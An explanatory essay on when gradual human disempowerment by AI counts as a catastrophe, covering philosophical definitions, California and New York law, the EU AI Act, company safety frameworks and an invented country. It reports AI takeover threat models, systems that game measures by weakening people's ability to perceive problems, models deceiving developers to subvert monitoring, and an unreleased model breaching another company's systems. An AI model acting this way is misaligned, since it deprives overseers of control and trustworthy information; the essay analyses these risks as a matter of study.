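# When a gradual loss of human influence to AI becomes a catastrophe

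## What a slow catastrophe would be and why its date matters

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. Researchers who study the worst outcomes of AI have mostly focused on faster processes, in which people misuse a system to build a weapon or AI systems slip out of control and seize power. A gradual loss involves no attack and, for a long time, perhaps no deaths. Some researchers nevertheless rank it with human extinction, while others deny that it is a catastrophe. Much of their disagreement is about what the word "catastrophe" covers and whether a process that takes decades can have a date.

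### Existential catastrophe and slow-onset risk

The standard vocabulary for the worst outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk* (2013) describes an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they make permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with civilisation intact but in a terrible form. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or another unrecoverable loss, and an existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe.

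The definition concerns potential, so a catastrophe need not hurt anyone at first. Ord compares it to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer that day, but the decision may already have determined how badly the child's life will go. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group on existential risk, quotes the comparison and concludes that humanity could lose its potential slowly, or without noticing.

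Nor does the loss have to be total. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. She thinks that the takeover should still count, and so she prefers to speak of expected value, meaning the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A catastrophe removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves leaves the fraction open, and finds both 90% and 50% reasonable. One version of her definition applies to a stretch of time. An existential catastrophe occurs between times t1 and t2 if

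E(t1) − E(t2) > α × [E(t1) − E(extinction)]

Here E(t) is the expected value given the real chances at time t, whether or not anyone knows them. E(extinction) is what the expected value would be if humanity died out immediately and painlessly, and α is the chosen fraction. Greaves leans towards a version that assesses single events on the available evidence, but the version with an interval suits a slow decline better. Suppose that α is 50% and that each year removes 3% of whatever expected value remains above the extinction baseline. No single year or decade comes near the threshold, but any span of 23 years passes it. By this definition, such a decline would be an existential catastrophe, though it could be dated only to within a generation.

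The United Nations office for disaster risk reduction (UNDRR, 2017) defines a slow-onset disaster as one that emerges gradually, such as drought, desertification, sea-level rise or epidemic disease. Earthquakes and flash floods are sudden-onset disasters. For AI, a slow-onset risk is one whose harm builds up over years through many small changes, none of which is a disaster by itself. Such a risk is not necessarily existential, since a region can recover from a drought, but its slowness makes it more likely to be neglected. Slow hazards in theory leave more time to respond, but according to UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters*, people often ignore them until they have become emergencies, when some of the damage may be irreversible.

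### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and argued that such a process could end in existential catastrophe. It first explains why institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more to keep institutions serving them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has taken about 60% of it for over a century, so people are both the main customers and the main workforce. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who can refuse an order. Culture depends on people too, because an ideology that ruins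 the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI systems may come to do that work too, and more cheaply. Firms that keep close human oversight of their decisions would then lose business to firms that do not, and governments would face the same pressure from rival governments. Once institutions can manage without people, strikes have little effect, and governments have less reason to care whether their citizens are educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get more of their revenue from oil or similar sources than from taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

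When people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, they become more likely to lose it over the others, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. A government could try to offset economic losses by taxing the profits from AI and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which moves the problem from the economy to politics. Companies that grow rich from AI can also weaken resistance to further automation by spending the money on lobbying and publicity, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

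In the milder form of this outcome, relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as before or become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. GDP grows, crime may fall and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They might also live under laws they cannot understand without AI's help.

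The early steps of this argument have better support than the later ones. Rentier states give some evidence that governments attend to the people they depend on. But nobody has observed an economy or a state that runs without human labour, so the claim about what would follow is an extrapolation. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect of depending on people is hard to recognise because the dependence has never been absent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms of both their scenario and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which smaller AI harms weaken society until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse.

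Even a reader who accepts every step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument won't learn when the catastrophe would occur. They list the thresholds beyond which human influence fails as an open research question, alongside their proposals for measuring that influence. They also give more than one reason for calling the outcome an existential catastrophe, and the conditions they describe might arise decades apart. In the milder form, humanity can no longer direct resources to the ends it chooses, which is a loss of potential even if nobody lives worse than today. In the harsher form, people may be unable to sustain themselves and could die out.

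### Three questions that a sudden disaster answers together

Someone who asks whether a gradual loss of human influence to AI is a catastrophe may want to know what makes it catastrophic, when the catastrophe occurs, or when anyone could know. Writers often treat these as one question, which does no harm for most disasters. When an earthquake levels a city, the deaths and ruins make it a disaster and fix its date, and the survivors know by evening that it was a disaster.

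When human influence declines slowly, different definitions of catastrophe can give different dates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and also permanently lose any realistic means of getting that ability back. More automation alone does not meet this criterion. If people lose their influence in one decade and the last means of restoring it in the next, the criterion places the catastrophe in the later decade. Someone who thinks the loss of influence is bad enough, whether or not people could reverse it, would choose the earlier decade, even if they agreed on all the facts.

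Greaves uses a thought experiment to separate when a catastrophe happens from when people know about it. A dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim for most people, and a resistance movement forms. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Everyone else keeps hoping, which is rational given their evidence, and may do so until the end of human history. Greaves holds that the catastrophe occurs at the takeover, so if the public later discovered that the regime was permanent, they would learn of a catastrophe that had already happened.

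That verdict sounds obvious, but it rules out a tempting definition. One might call an event an existential catastrophe if learning of it would sharply lower a reasonable person's expectations for the future. The discovery would then count as a catastrophe in its own right, because the news is so bad. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would bring about. Finding proof that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the date stays where it was. (She allows that one could reasonably defend the other answer.)

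One can also judge whether an event is an existential catastrophe ex post, by what followed, or ex ante, by what one could expect beforehand. Suppose a dictatorship looks permanent but falls after ten years. Judged ex post, its arrival was not an existential catastrophe, but people in its second year could not have been sure of that. People can make an ex ante judgement at once, but they will sometimes apply the term to events that turn out much less badly.

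Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) suggests that, with AI, there may be no discrete point at which most people recognise that things have gone wrong. It describes a world full of systems that pursue simple, measurable goals. For a while people notice the problems and correct them. Later the systems do better on their measures by weakening people's ability to perceive problems and by producing convincing accounts of where the world is heading. If Christiano is right, the decline damages people's ability to tell when it became a catastrophe, so waiting for them to agree that it has is a poor way to find out.

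### Who needs an answer

Forecasters need a convention for dating a slow catastrophe, because their estimates can depend heavily on which event they count. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He assigned 40 of those percentage points to a loss of control between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. On Critch's views, the chance of catastrophe by this route before 2040 is at least 40% if the catastrophe is the loss of control, but close to zero if it is the death of the last humans. In his own estimates, Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to its point of no return, the last moment at which some available course of action could still avert it.

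Legislators have a harder task, because they need a sign that officials can observe while there is still time to act, and a reason for the law that will stand up to objections about cost. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to sacrifice real economic value, and the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A legislature that cannot say what it is preventing, or by when, will struggle to defend such a limit.

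*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models one route to gradual loss of control: AI becomes capable at many tasks, businesses adopt it widely, and people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford to live. The paper locates the hazard in general capability, which is also what customers want. This is difficult for AI developers because they cannot remove the hazard before release as they could a fault. The paper concludes that much of the risk management has to happen later, in how society adopts the systems and provides for people's needs. A developer who accepts this still has to decide at what stage of that process, if any, to stop selling.

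Early on, people who might resist have little proof and would give up real benefits by resisting. Later, protest may no longer work, since a state with AI surveillance and automated forces could predict unrest and shut it down before it exerted any pressure. The resistance movement in Greaves's story is still organising after the last chance has gone.

### An invented country

In this invented example, a prosperous country lets AI systems make a growing share of the important decisions in its ministries, courts, banks and hospitals without human review. The share rises by 2 percentage points a year.

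| Year | Share of important decisions that AI makes without human review | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | The count begins |
| 15 | 40% | The last people able to check the systems' work retire |
| 30 | 70% | The systems that enforce the rules also come to control their amendment, so the arrangement maintains itself |
| 34 | 78% | In a survey, 80% of residents say they are satisfied |
| 36 | 82% | A supply failure kills 200 people, but society does not collapse |
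| 40 | 90% | The count ends |

Harm to one country cannot destroy humanity's potential, and its neighbours might come to its aid. The case is a small-scale version of a process that Kulveit and colleagues expect to be global, which would leave no outside country to help.

The share rises by the same 2 points every year, so by itself it does not single out a year. It passes one half in year 20, when nothing else of note happens. Residents lose a skill with the retirements in year 15, though they could perhaps rebuild it with enough time and money. The change in year 30 also removes their power to alter the rules. By the time of the survey they have lost both, and most are content. Someone looking back from year 37 would probably name the supply failure as the worst event of the decade, though it had no effect on who makes the decisions.

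## The view that a catastrophe is an event, and the laws and frameworks built on it

People who think a catastrophe must be an event would probably date the invented country's catastrophe to year 36, when the supply failure killed 200 residents. Some would deny that the country had a catastrophe, since society carried on. Most laws, company policies and forecasting questions about AI catastrophes rest on some form of this view. These event-based frameworks identify a catastrophe by a bounded incident and a count of deaths or damage.

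### Reasons to require an event

The philosophical version of this view comes from Ord's *The Precipice*. In a passage that Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is "bad in sum". He adds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed".

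Kasirzadeh treats Ord's passage as part of a conventional view in which AI catastrophes are abrupt, but Ord's wording does not require abruptness. A moment can be decisive without being sudden, violent or even visible. Ord dates a delayed catastrophe to its point of no return, so a slow decline could contain a catastrophic event in his sense. Lawmakers and companies usually use a narrower definition, which requires an incident that kills people or destroys property.

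There are good practical reasons to treat a catastrophe as an event. After an explosion, investigators can count the dead and examine the wreckage, and people with opposite politics will usually accept the count. It is harder to agree on whether people have less influence over their government than they had twenty years ago, because the answer depends on what counts as influence, and whose. An incident also has a time and a place, so investigators can trace it to a faulty part or a bad decision, and a court can decide who should pay. Many liability insurance policies pay per occurrence, so the insurer has to know when an occurrence began and ended. Similarly, forecasters can't score a prediction without a way to tell whether the predicted event happened.

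Requiring an event also stops people from calling every bad trend a catastrophe. A determined advocate can extrapolate falling birth rates, growing public debt or a decline in reported close friendships into ruin. If all of these are catastrophes, the word no longer helps a government decide what to deal with first. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, as are those for declaring a famine or limiting global warming, but a company with 15 days to file a report needs a threshold to tell whether it must file one.

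Greaves considers how much of the harm has to fall within the event. In one example, someone helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is born later, and a permanent dictatorship results a century afterwards. If an existential catastrophe is anything that brings about an enormous loss, then helping the stranger was one. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", though not absurd. Counting only the harm that belongs to the event itself would avoid this result. The deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 would still count, because they are part of what people mean by "the tsunami".

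Greaves points out, however, that the test excludes the standard examples of existential catastrophe. If a permanent dictatorship took over the world, most of the loss would come in the centuries after the takeover. The test is doubtful even for ordinary disasters, since the harm of a pandemic plausibly includes damage to schooling and the economy in later years. So a philosopher can require a decisive event, as Ord does, but cannot also require that the deaths or losses occur during it. California's and New York's laws require that the harm arise from a single incident, but not that it occur during the incident, so people who died weeks after the release of a pathogen would still count.

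### The definitions in law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. The first is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and the second is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Either must arise "from a single incident", and during that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

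- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that, in a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from the lawful activity of the federal government.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", some of which involve no casualties. One kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 therefore covers some early warning signs, but only those of a catastrophe as it defines the term, so a slow loss of influence still does not qualify.

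MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people and included harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A course of conduct can last for years. A later version, analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly, set the threshold at 50 people and kept only the "single incident". The enacted law covers smaller disasters than the earlier draft did, but leaves less room for harm that people inflict gradually.

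New York has since adopted almost the same definition. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars, the same "single incident" wording and the same list of things that the model must do. Developers get 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days. New York also specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a stock-market crash would not reach the billion-dollar threshold by itself.

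The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines both "serious incident" and "systemic risk", and only the first requires an event. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A single death is enough, and a breach of rights can qualify without one. Systemic risk is broader. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could have a significant impact on the EU market, including through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. The Act sets no minimum number of victims for systemic risk.

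A Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail on what systemic risk means. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that the Code lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code also gives traits that can guide the selection of risks. Two of these traits fit gradual disempowerment well: a harm may compound or cascade, and it may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Another trait, high velocity, does not fit. A developer could therefore cite the Code as a reason to study slow harms, or cite the velocity trait as a reason to leave them out.

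OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both SB 53 and the Code, is one example of how developers may use this room. Its definition of systemic risk "includes" contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, so in principle it could cover other harms. One of its four risk categories is harmful manipulation, which includes campaigns that distort public opinion or undermine democratic processes. But OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI's method is thus least developed for the risk that bears most directly on a society's epistemic health, meaning how well it produces, checks and shares knowledge.

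### The definitions in company policies

OpenAI also has a voluntary policy, which can go further than the law requires. The early version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severely harm or kill many people. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a decline over thirty years could have met the definition if it was costly enough.

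Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more selective. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A loss of human influence that took decades would meet the last criterion if nobody could reverse it, because a harm can be either instantaneous or irremediable. The "measurable" criterion is harder to meet, because there is no agreed measure of human influence that a company could use to test a model before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to the whole approach because it applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

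The same revision gave less weight to some slower harms. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, but OpenAI included manipulation as a category again in the document it wrote for regulators.

OpenAI is changing the framework again. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the reason was a new model, Astra, which had come close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. A different unreleased OpenAI model had also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI denied that it was reacting only to the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists the new measures, which include stronger monitoring,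 safeguards earlier in development and more computing power for studying how the systems reason. All of these measures concern how a model behaves while OpenAI builds and tests it, and the list includes no change to the kinds of harm that OpenAI tracks.

Other developers started from similar definitions. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This threshold comes closer to covering a slow harm, but it still applies to one model at a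 time. Gradual loss of human influence is not one of the three areas in which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agree on the threats. *Dimensional Characterization* lists those areas as weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

### The definitions in forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is precise enough to settle almost any dispute about whether a catastrophe has happened, but the five-year limit can exclude larger losses of life that happen slowly. Leaving births aside, a process that killed 1% of the people alive each year for 50 years would kill about 40% of humanity. It would not count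 as a catastrophe under this definition, because it would never kill more than 5% in any five-year period.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly "permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. Disempowerment in this sense requires neither deaths nor a deadline, so a gradual loss of influence could qualify. However, because the question combines disempowerment with extinction, readers can't tell how much of a 10% answer is for each. Unlike a tournament that scores its participants, the survey doesn't have to specify when disempowerment would begin, because it only collects opinions.

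### Applying three definitions to the invented country

In the invented country, the supply failure in year 36 killed 200 people, well over the threshold of 50 in California's definition. But to meet that definition, the failure would also have to involve a frontier model that helped with a weapon, did something that would be a crime if a human did it, or evaded control. If a system that the ministry had properly authorised only misjudged how much fuel the hospitals needed, it did none of these things. The deadliest event in the country's forty years would then fall outside the definition, partly because the country had willingly handed over the decision.

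The EU's definition of a serious incident is easier to meet. The deaths in Year 36 would certainly count if an AI system had led to them, even indirectly. Some earlier hospital deaths and court rulings might also count, if AI decisions killed a patient or violated someone's rights. Each would be a separate incident, and officials could investigate and close every one without asking who makes the country's decisions.

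The tournament's definition would count nothing, even scaled down to one country, because 200 people are nowhere near 10% of the population.

None of the three gives any weight to year 15, when the last people able to check the systems retire, or to year 30, when residents lose the power to change the rules. AI Impacts' phrase could cover year 30 if the loss was severe and permanent, because it describes the condition people end up in rather than what happened on a particular day.

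### Why slow harms do not fit

The country's decline would be hard to report under California's or New York's law, because a report of a critical safety incident has to include a date. The developer's deadline for reporting also starts at a particular moment. In California it starts when the incident is discovered, and in New York when the developer concludes that one has occurred or has good reason to believe it. Under Greaves's definition for an interval, one could say only that a catastrophe happened somewhere between two years, perhaps decades apart. That is a reasonable description of a slow decline, but it doesn't identify a moment from which to count a 72-hour deadline.

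The decline also has no single cause. If 40 models from 12 companies each made a few per cent of the country's decisions, removing any one model would change very little, because a competitor's model would take over its work. It would then be hard to argue that any one model "materially contributed" to the outcome, and even harder to show that the outcome would not have happened without it, as Anthropic's 2023 wording required.

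Having so many causes also makes it unclear who is responsible. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their duties on the companies that develop frontier models, but in the invented country, ministries, courts, banks and hospitals chose to use the models, most of them probably for sensible reasons. The RAISE Act expressly allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm, and here that argument might well be correct. If a government chooses to hand over its own decisions, the exclusion for lawful federal activity could also apply.

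Nobody can list the victims either. The laws count deaths, serious injuries and property. Both states include intangible property, but a person's say in how they are governed is not an asset they can value and claim for. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, most people would also be richer than before, so an official looking for financial losses might find gains.

The last difficulty is that risk assessors often multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, which leaves out how earlier decisions have affected people's ability to catch later mistakes. In Kasirzadeh's medical example, a chatbot gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A thousand consultations then have an expected cost of $5 million, whether they are the first thousand that a hospital hands over to AI or the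 last. But during the first thousand, the hospital is still full of doctors who can spot a pattern of bad advice, and by the last thousand it no longer is.

One could add such a term by letting the probability and the severity rise with the share of decisions that AI already makes. The mathematics is not difficult, but someone would have to assess the whole system, and company frameworks assess one model at a time. OpenAI asks whether the risks of a given model stay within acceptable levels. A model that raised AI's share of the country's decisions from 50% to 52% could easily pass, and so could a later model that raised it further.

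### A chart that needs an event

*Dimensional Characterization* shows how hard it is to avoid treating catastrophes as events, even for an author who sees the problem. The paper sorts catastrophic AI risks by features such as intent and the number of agents involved, then models each risk as a hazard that leads to an event, which leads to a consequence. This works well for biological weapons, where the hazard is a model that can help design a pathogen, the event is its release, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

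The paper explains that the risk of gradual loss of control arises from many systems interacting as society comes to depend on them, not from one agent that causes "a single defining event". The three-stage model still includes an event, which the paper gives as "AI displaces human labour". The hazard is AI with general capabilities, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy.

The paper can call the displacement of labour an event without strictly contradicting itself, because it borrows its definition from a risk management standard, where an event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". But if a change that takes thirty years counts as an event, then identifying the event no longer means identifying a date, a place or a culprit, which were the reasons for wanting one. The paper has a similar problem with environmental harm, because it states that no single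 event triggers this harm, yet lists the increasing use of carbon-intensive energy as the event.

The paper also uses a sudden event as its historical comparison for gradual loss of control. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in under half an hour, temporarily erasing nearly $1 trillion of market value. High-frequency trading algorithms made the fall much worse. According to the paper, the shift to automated trading had taken years and made a sudden crash possible. The comparison is fair for a decline that ends in a collapse, but less relevant to the milder form of gradual disempowerment, in which the markets might work smoothly throughout. The paper also does not assign probabilities or severities to any of its risks, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how much to worry about the displacement of labour.

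### The defenders' replies

Defenders of event-based definitions could argue that a slow decline would cause incidents along the way, and that these would alert people in time. The breach of Hugging Face offers some support, since it killed no one but still helped lead OpenAI to tighten its safety practices. OpenAI's procedure after an incident includes finding the root cause and making longer-term fixes. A similarly thorough investigation of the supply failure in year 36 might well have found that nobody was left who could check the systems, but by then residents had been unable to change the rules for six years. Incidents give useful warning only if they come early enough and investigators look beyond the immediate fault. A decline in which the systems worked well might produce few incidents until late.

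A better reply is that slow harms belong to other branches of law, so a statute about frontier models does not need to cover them. Labour law deals with dismissals, competition law with dominant companies, and constitutional law with the powers of the state. New York's law adds its duties to those under other laws and leaves existing rights and remedies in force. California's law overrides only local rules that specifically concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Neither law stops a legislature from regulating the slow transfer of decisions to AI in a separate act.

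Legal history gives this reply some support. Judith Sindell developed tumours years after her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy, and she could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue several manufacturers and recover damages from each according to its market share, so courts can sometimes assign liability without knowing which company caused the harm. Governments have also acted on a slow harm before it became a disaster. *Dimensional Characterization* recounts how researchers proposed in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators might destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase those chemicals out, and it came into force two years later.

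Both cases had advantages that gradual disempowerment lacks. Doctors could diagnose a tumour, scientists could measure the ozone, and manufacturers could stop making the particular product that caused the harm. In gradual disempowerment, the harm is a change in who makes decisions, and its source is general-purpose AI, which is itself the product that customers want.

In the invented country, the other branches of law would each deal with part of the decline. A tribunal could rule on a dismissal, and a court could overturn a ministry's decision about someone's benefits. The retirements in year 15 would break no law. Nobody would be responsible for assessing the decline as a whole. Kasirzadeh finds a similar gap in research, where people separate the "social" risks of AI from the existential ones by scope and severity, and rarely study how social risks might become existential.

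Constitutional law is the body of law that most plausibly applies in year 30, because a constitution can forbid AI systems to amend the rules they enforce before anyone has died. But by then AI makes 70% of the important decisions without human review, including decisions in the courts that would have to enforce the ban. Relying on constitutional law assumes that these courts will go on working as before while people lose influence over them.

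A defender could answer that the legislature should pass the ban in year 1, while people still make most of the courts' decisions. That would be sensible, but the drafters would have to specify which powers people must keep. They couldn't copy this from the definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which count deaths, injuries and property damage.

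## The view that the catastrophe is the point of no return

The invented country's legislature could still pass an effective ban in year 1, but in year 30 it probably could not. The last year in which residents can protect their power to change the rules falls somewhere in between. Some researchers think the date that matters is when this last chance passes, even if nobody notices anything unusual at the time. They would regard the supply failure in year 36 as a side issue, and the change in year 30 as a late result of the missed chance.

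### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) responds to people who plan their careers around the date of an AI takeover. In the obvious sense, a takeover means that AI systems control the world politically, give people orders and hold a monopoly on violence. Someone who expects this in twenty years may feel free to spend the first six on a doctorate. Kokotajlo replies that the doctorate is useful only if its holder can still change anything afterwards. The date to plan around is therefore the day when people working on the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. That day could come years before the milestones forecasters usually watch for, such as the world economy doubling in four years.

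Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI but not released it, and nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals people intend. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The AI systems might need years to conquer the world, but people have already lost. In the second, weak and specialised systems spread through the economy and improve faster than safety research does. They make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but that has made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI companies to take the risk seriously.

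The examples of the profitable systems and the persuasion tools are closer to gradual disempowerment. In both, people lose the ability to organise a response without any AI system having to disobey anyone. An observer watching only for very capable machines would miss this loss.

Kokotajlo cites Ord, who dates delayed catastrophes in the same way and gives climate change as his example. Kokotajlo later added that other things, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, can also end someone's chance to act, and that someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should allow for them too.

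This seems sound as advice on planning. Calling the missed chance the catastrophe is a further claim, and it requires a reason to think that the loss itself happens at that point. If a patient misses the last day on which a treatment would work, missing it decides the outcome, but most people would say that the loss comes when the patient dies.

### The last chance in the invented country

Suppose that only one remedy would work in the invented country. Residents have to train new people who can check the AI systems' work, and then return enough decisions to them to block the change in year 30. The longer residents wait, the longer this takes, because fewer experienced people remain to teach and there are more systems to understand. If they begin in year t, rebuilding takes t/2 − 3 years. To finish by year 30, they need

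t + (t/2 − 3) ≤ 30

so t can be at most 22.

| Year in which rebuilding begins | Years it takes | Year in which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 16 | 5 | 21 |
| 22 | 8 | 30 |
| 23 | 8.5 | 31.5 |
| 26 | 10 | 36 |

Year 22 is the last year in which residents can start in time, because the work takes 8 years and they have 8 left. Each year of delay adds six months to the work and leaves one year less to do it, so in year 23 they need 8.5 years and have 7. In year 22 AI makes 54% of the important decisions without human review, up from 52% the year before, and residents have no particular reason to think this increase matters more than any other.

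This calculation uses a deadline that residents would not know. Suppose their best experts think the rules are equally likely to close in any year from 26 to 35. If rebuilding begins in year 19, it will end in time whichever year the rules close. If it begins in year 22, it has only a 60% chance of ending in time, so residents would be foolish to aim for that year. The chance falls to 40% for a start in year 23, 10% for year 25 and zero for year 26. Someone who knows the whole story can name the exact year of the last chance, but for the people who have to decide, the chance of finishing in time falls from certainty to zero over seven years.

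### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give a reason to think that the loss happens at the earlier date. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming is impossible for decades and everyone dies. People lost most of what their future could have been when the regime took hold, and after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone. If only extinction counted as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe would be the eruption, thousands of years later.

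Bostrom's definition, which refers to the permanent and drastic destruction of potential, also puts the catastrophe at the start of the regime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the definition is hard to apply if people have a slight chance of escape. People have the same reasons to avoid this regime as one they could never escape, so it would be wrong to say that no existential catastrophe has occurred. But if people do escape, the loss was not permanent and so does not meet the definition.

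Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, a definition Greaves later developed. The start of the regime then qualifies even if some hope of escape remains. If that hope later disappears, a second existential catastrophe has occurred, because most of the remaining expected value is gone. They call an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

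This definition explains why a missed chance can itself be a catastrophe, but it doesn't always give the same date as the point of no return. The point of no return depends on what people could still do, whereas expected value depends on what they are likely to do. In the invented country, residents could start rebuilding as late as year 22. Suppose that in year 12 every major party promises to continue automating, and the chance that anyone will start in time drops from 80% to 5%. The country loses much of its expected value in year 12, although residents could still start rebuilding at any time in the next ten years.

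Greaves would side with the earlier date. She considers measuring humanity's potential by how well things would go if humanity took the best possible course of action, which is close to the idea behind a point of no return. She rejects this measure because many catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to take that course. She also rejects measuring potential by the best future that remains possible, since almost nothing is ever strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity.

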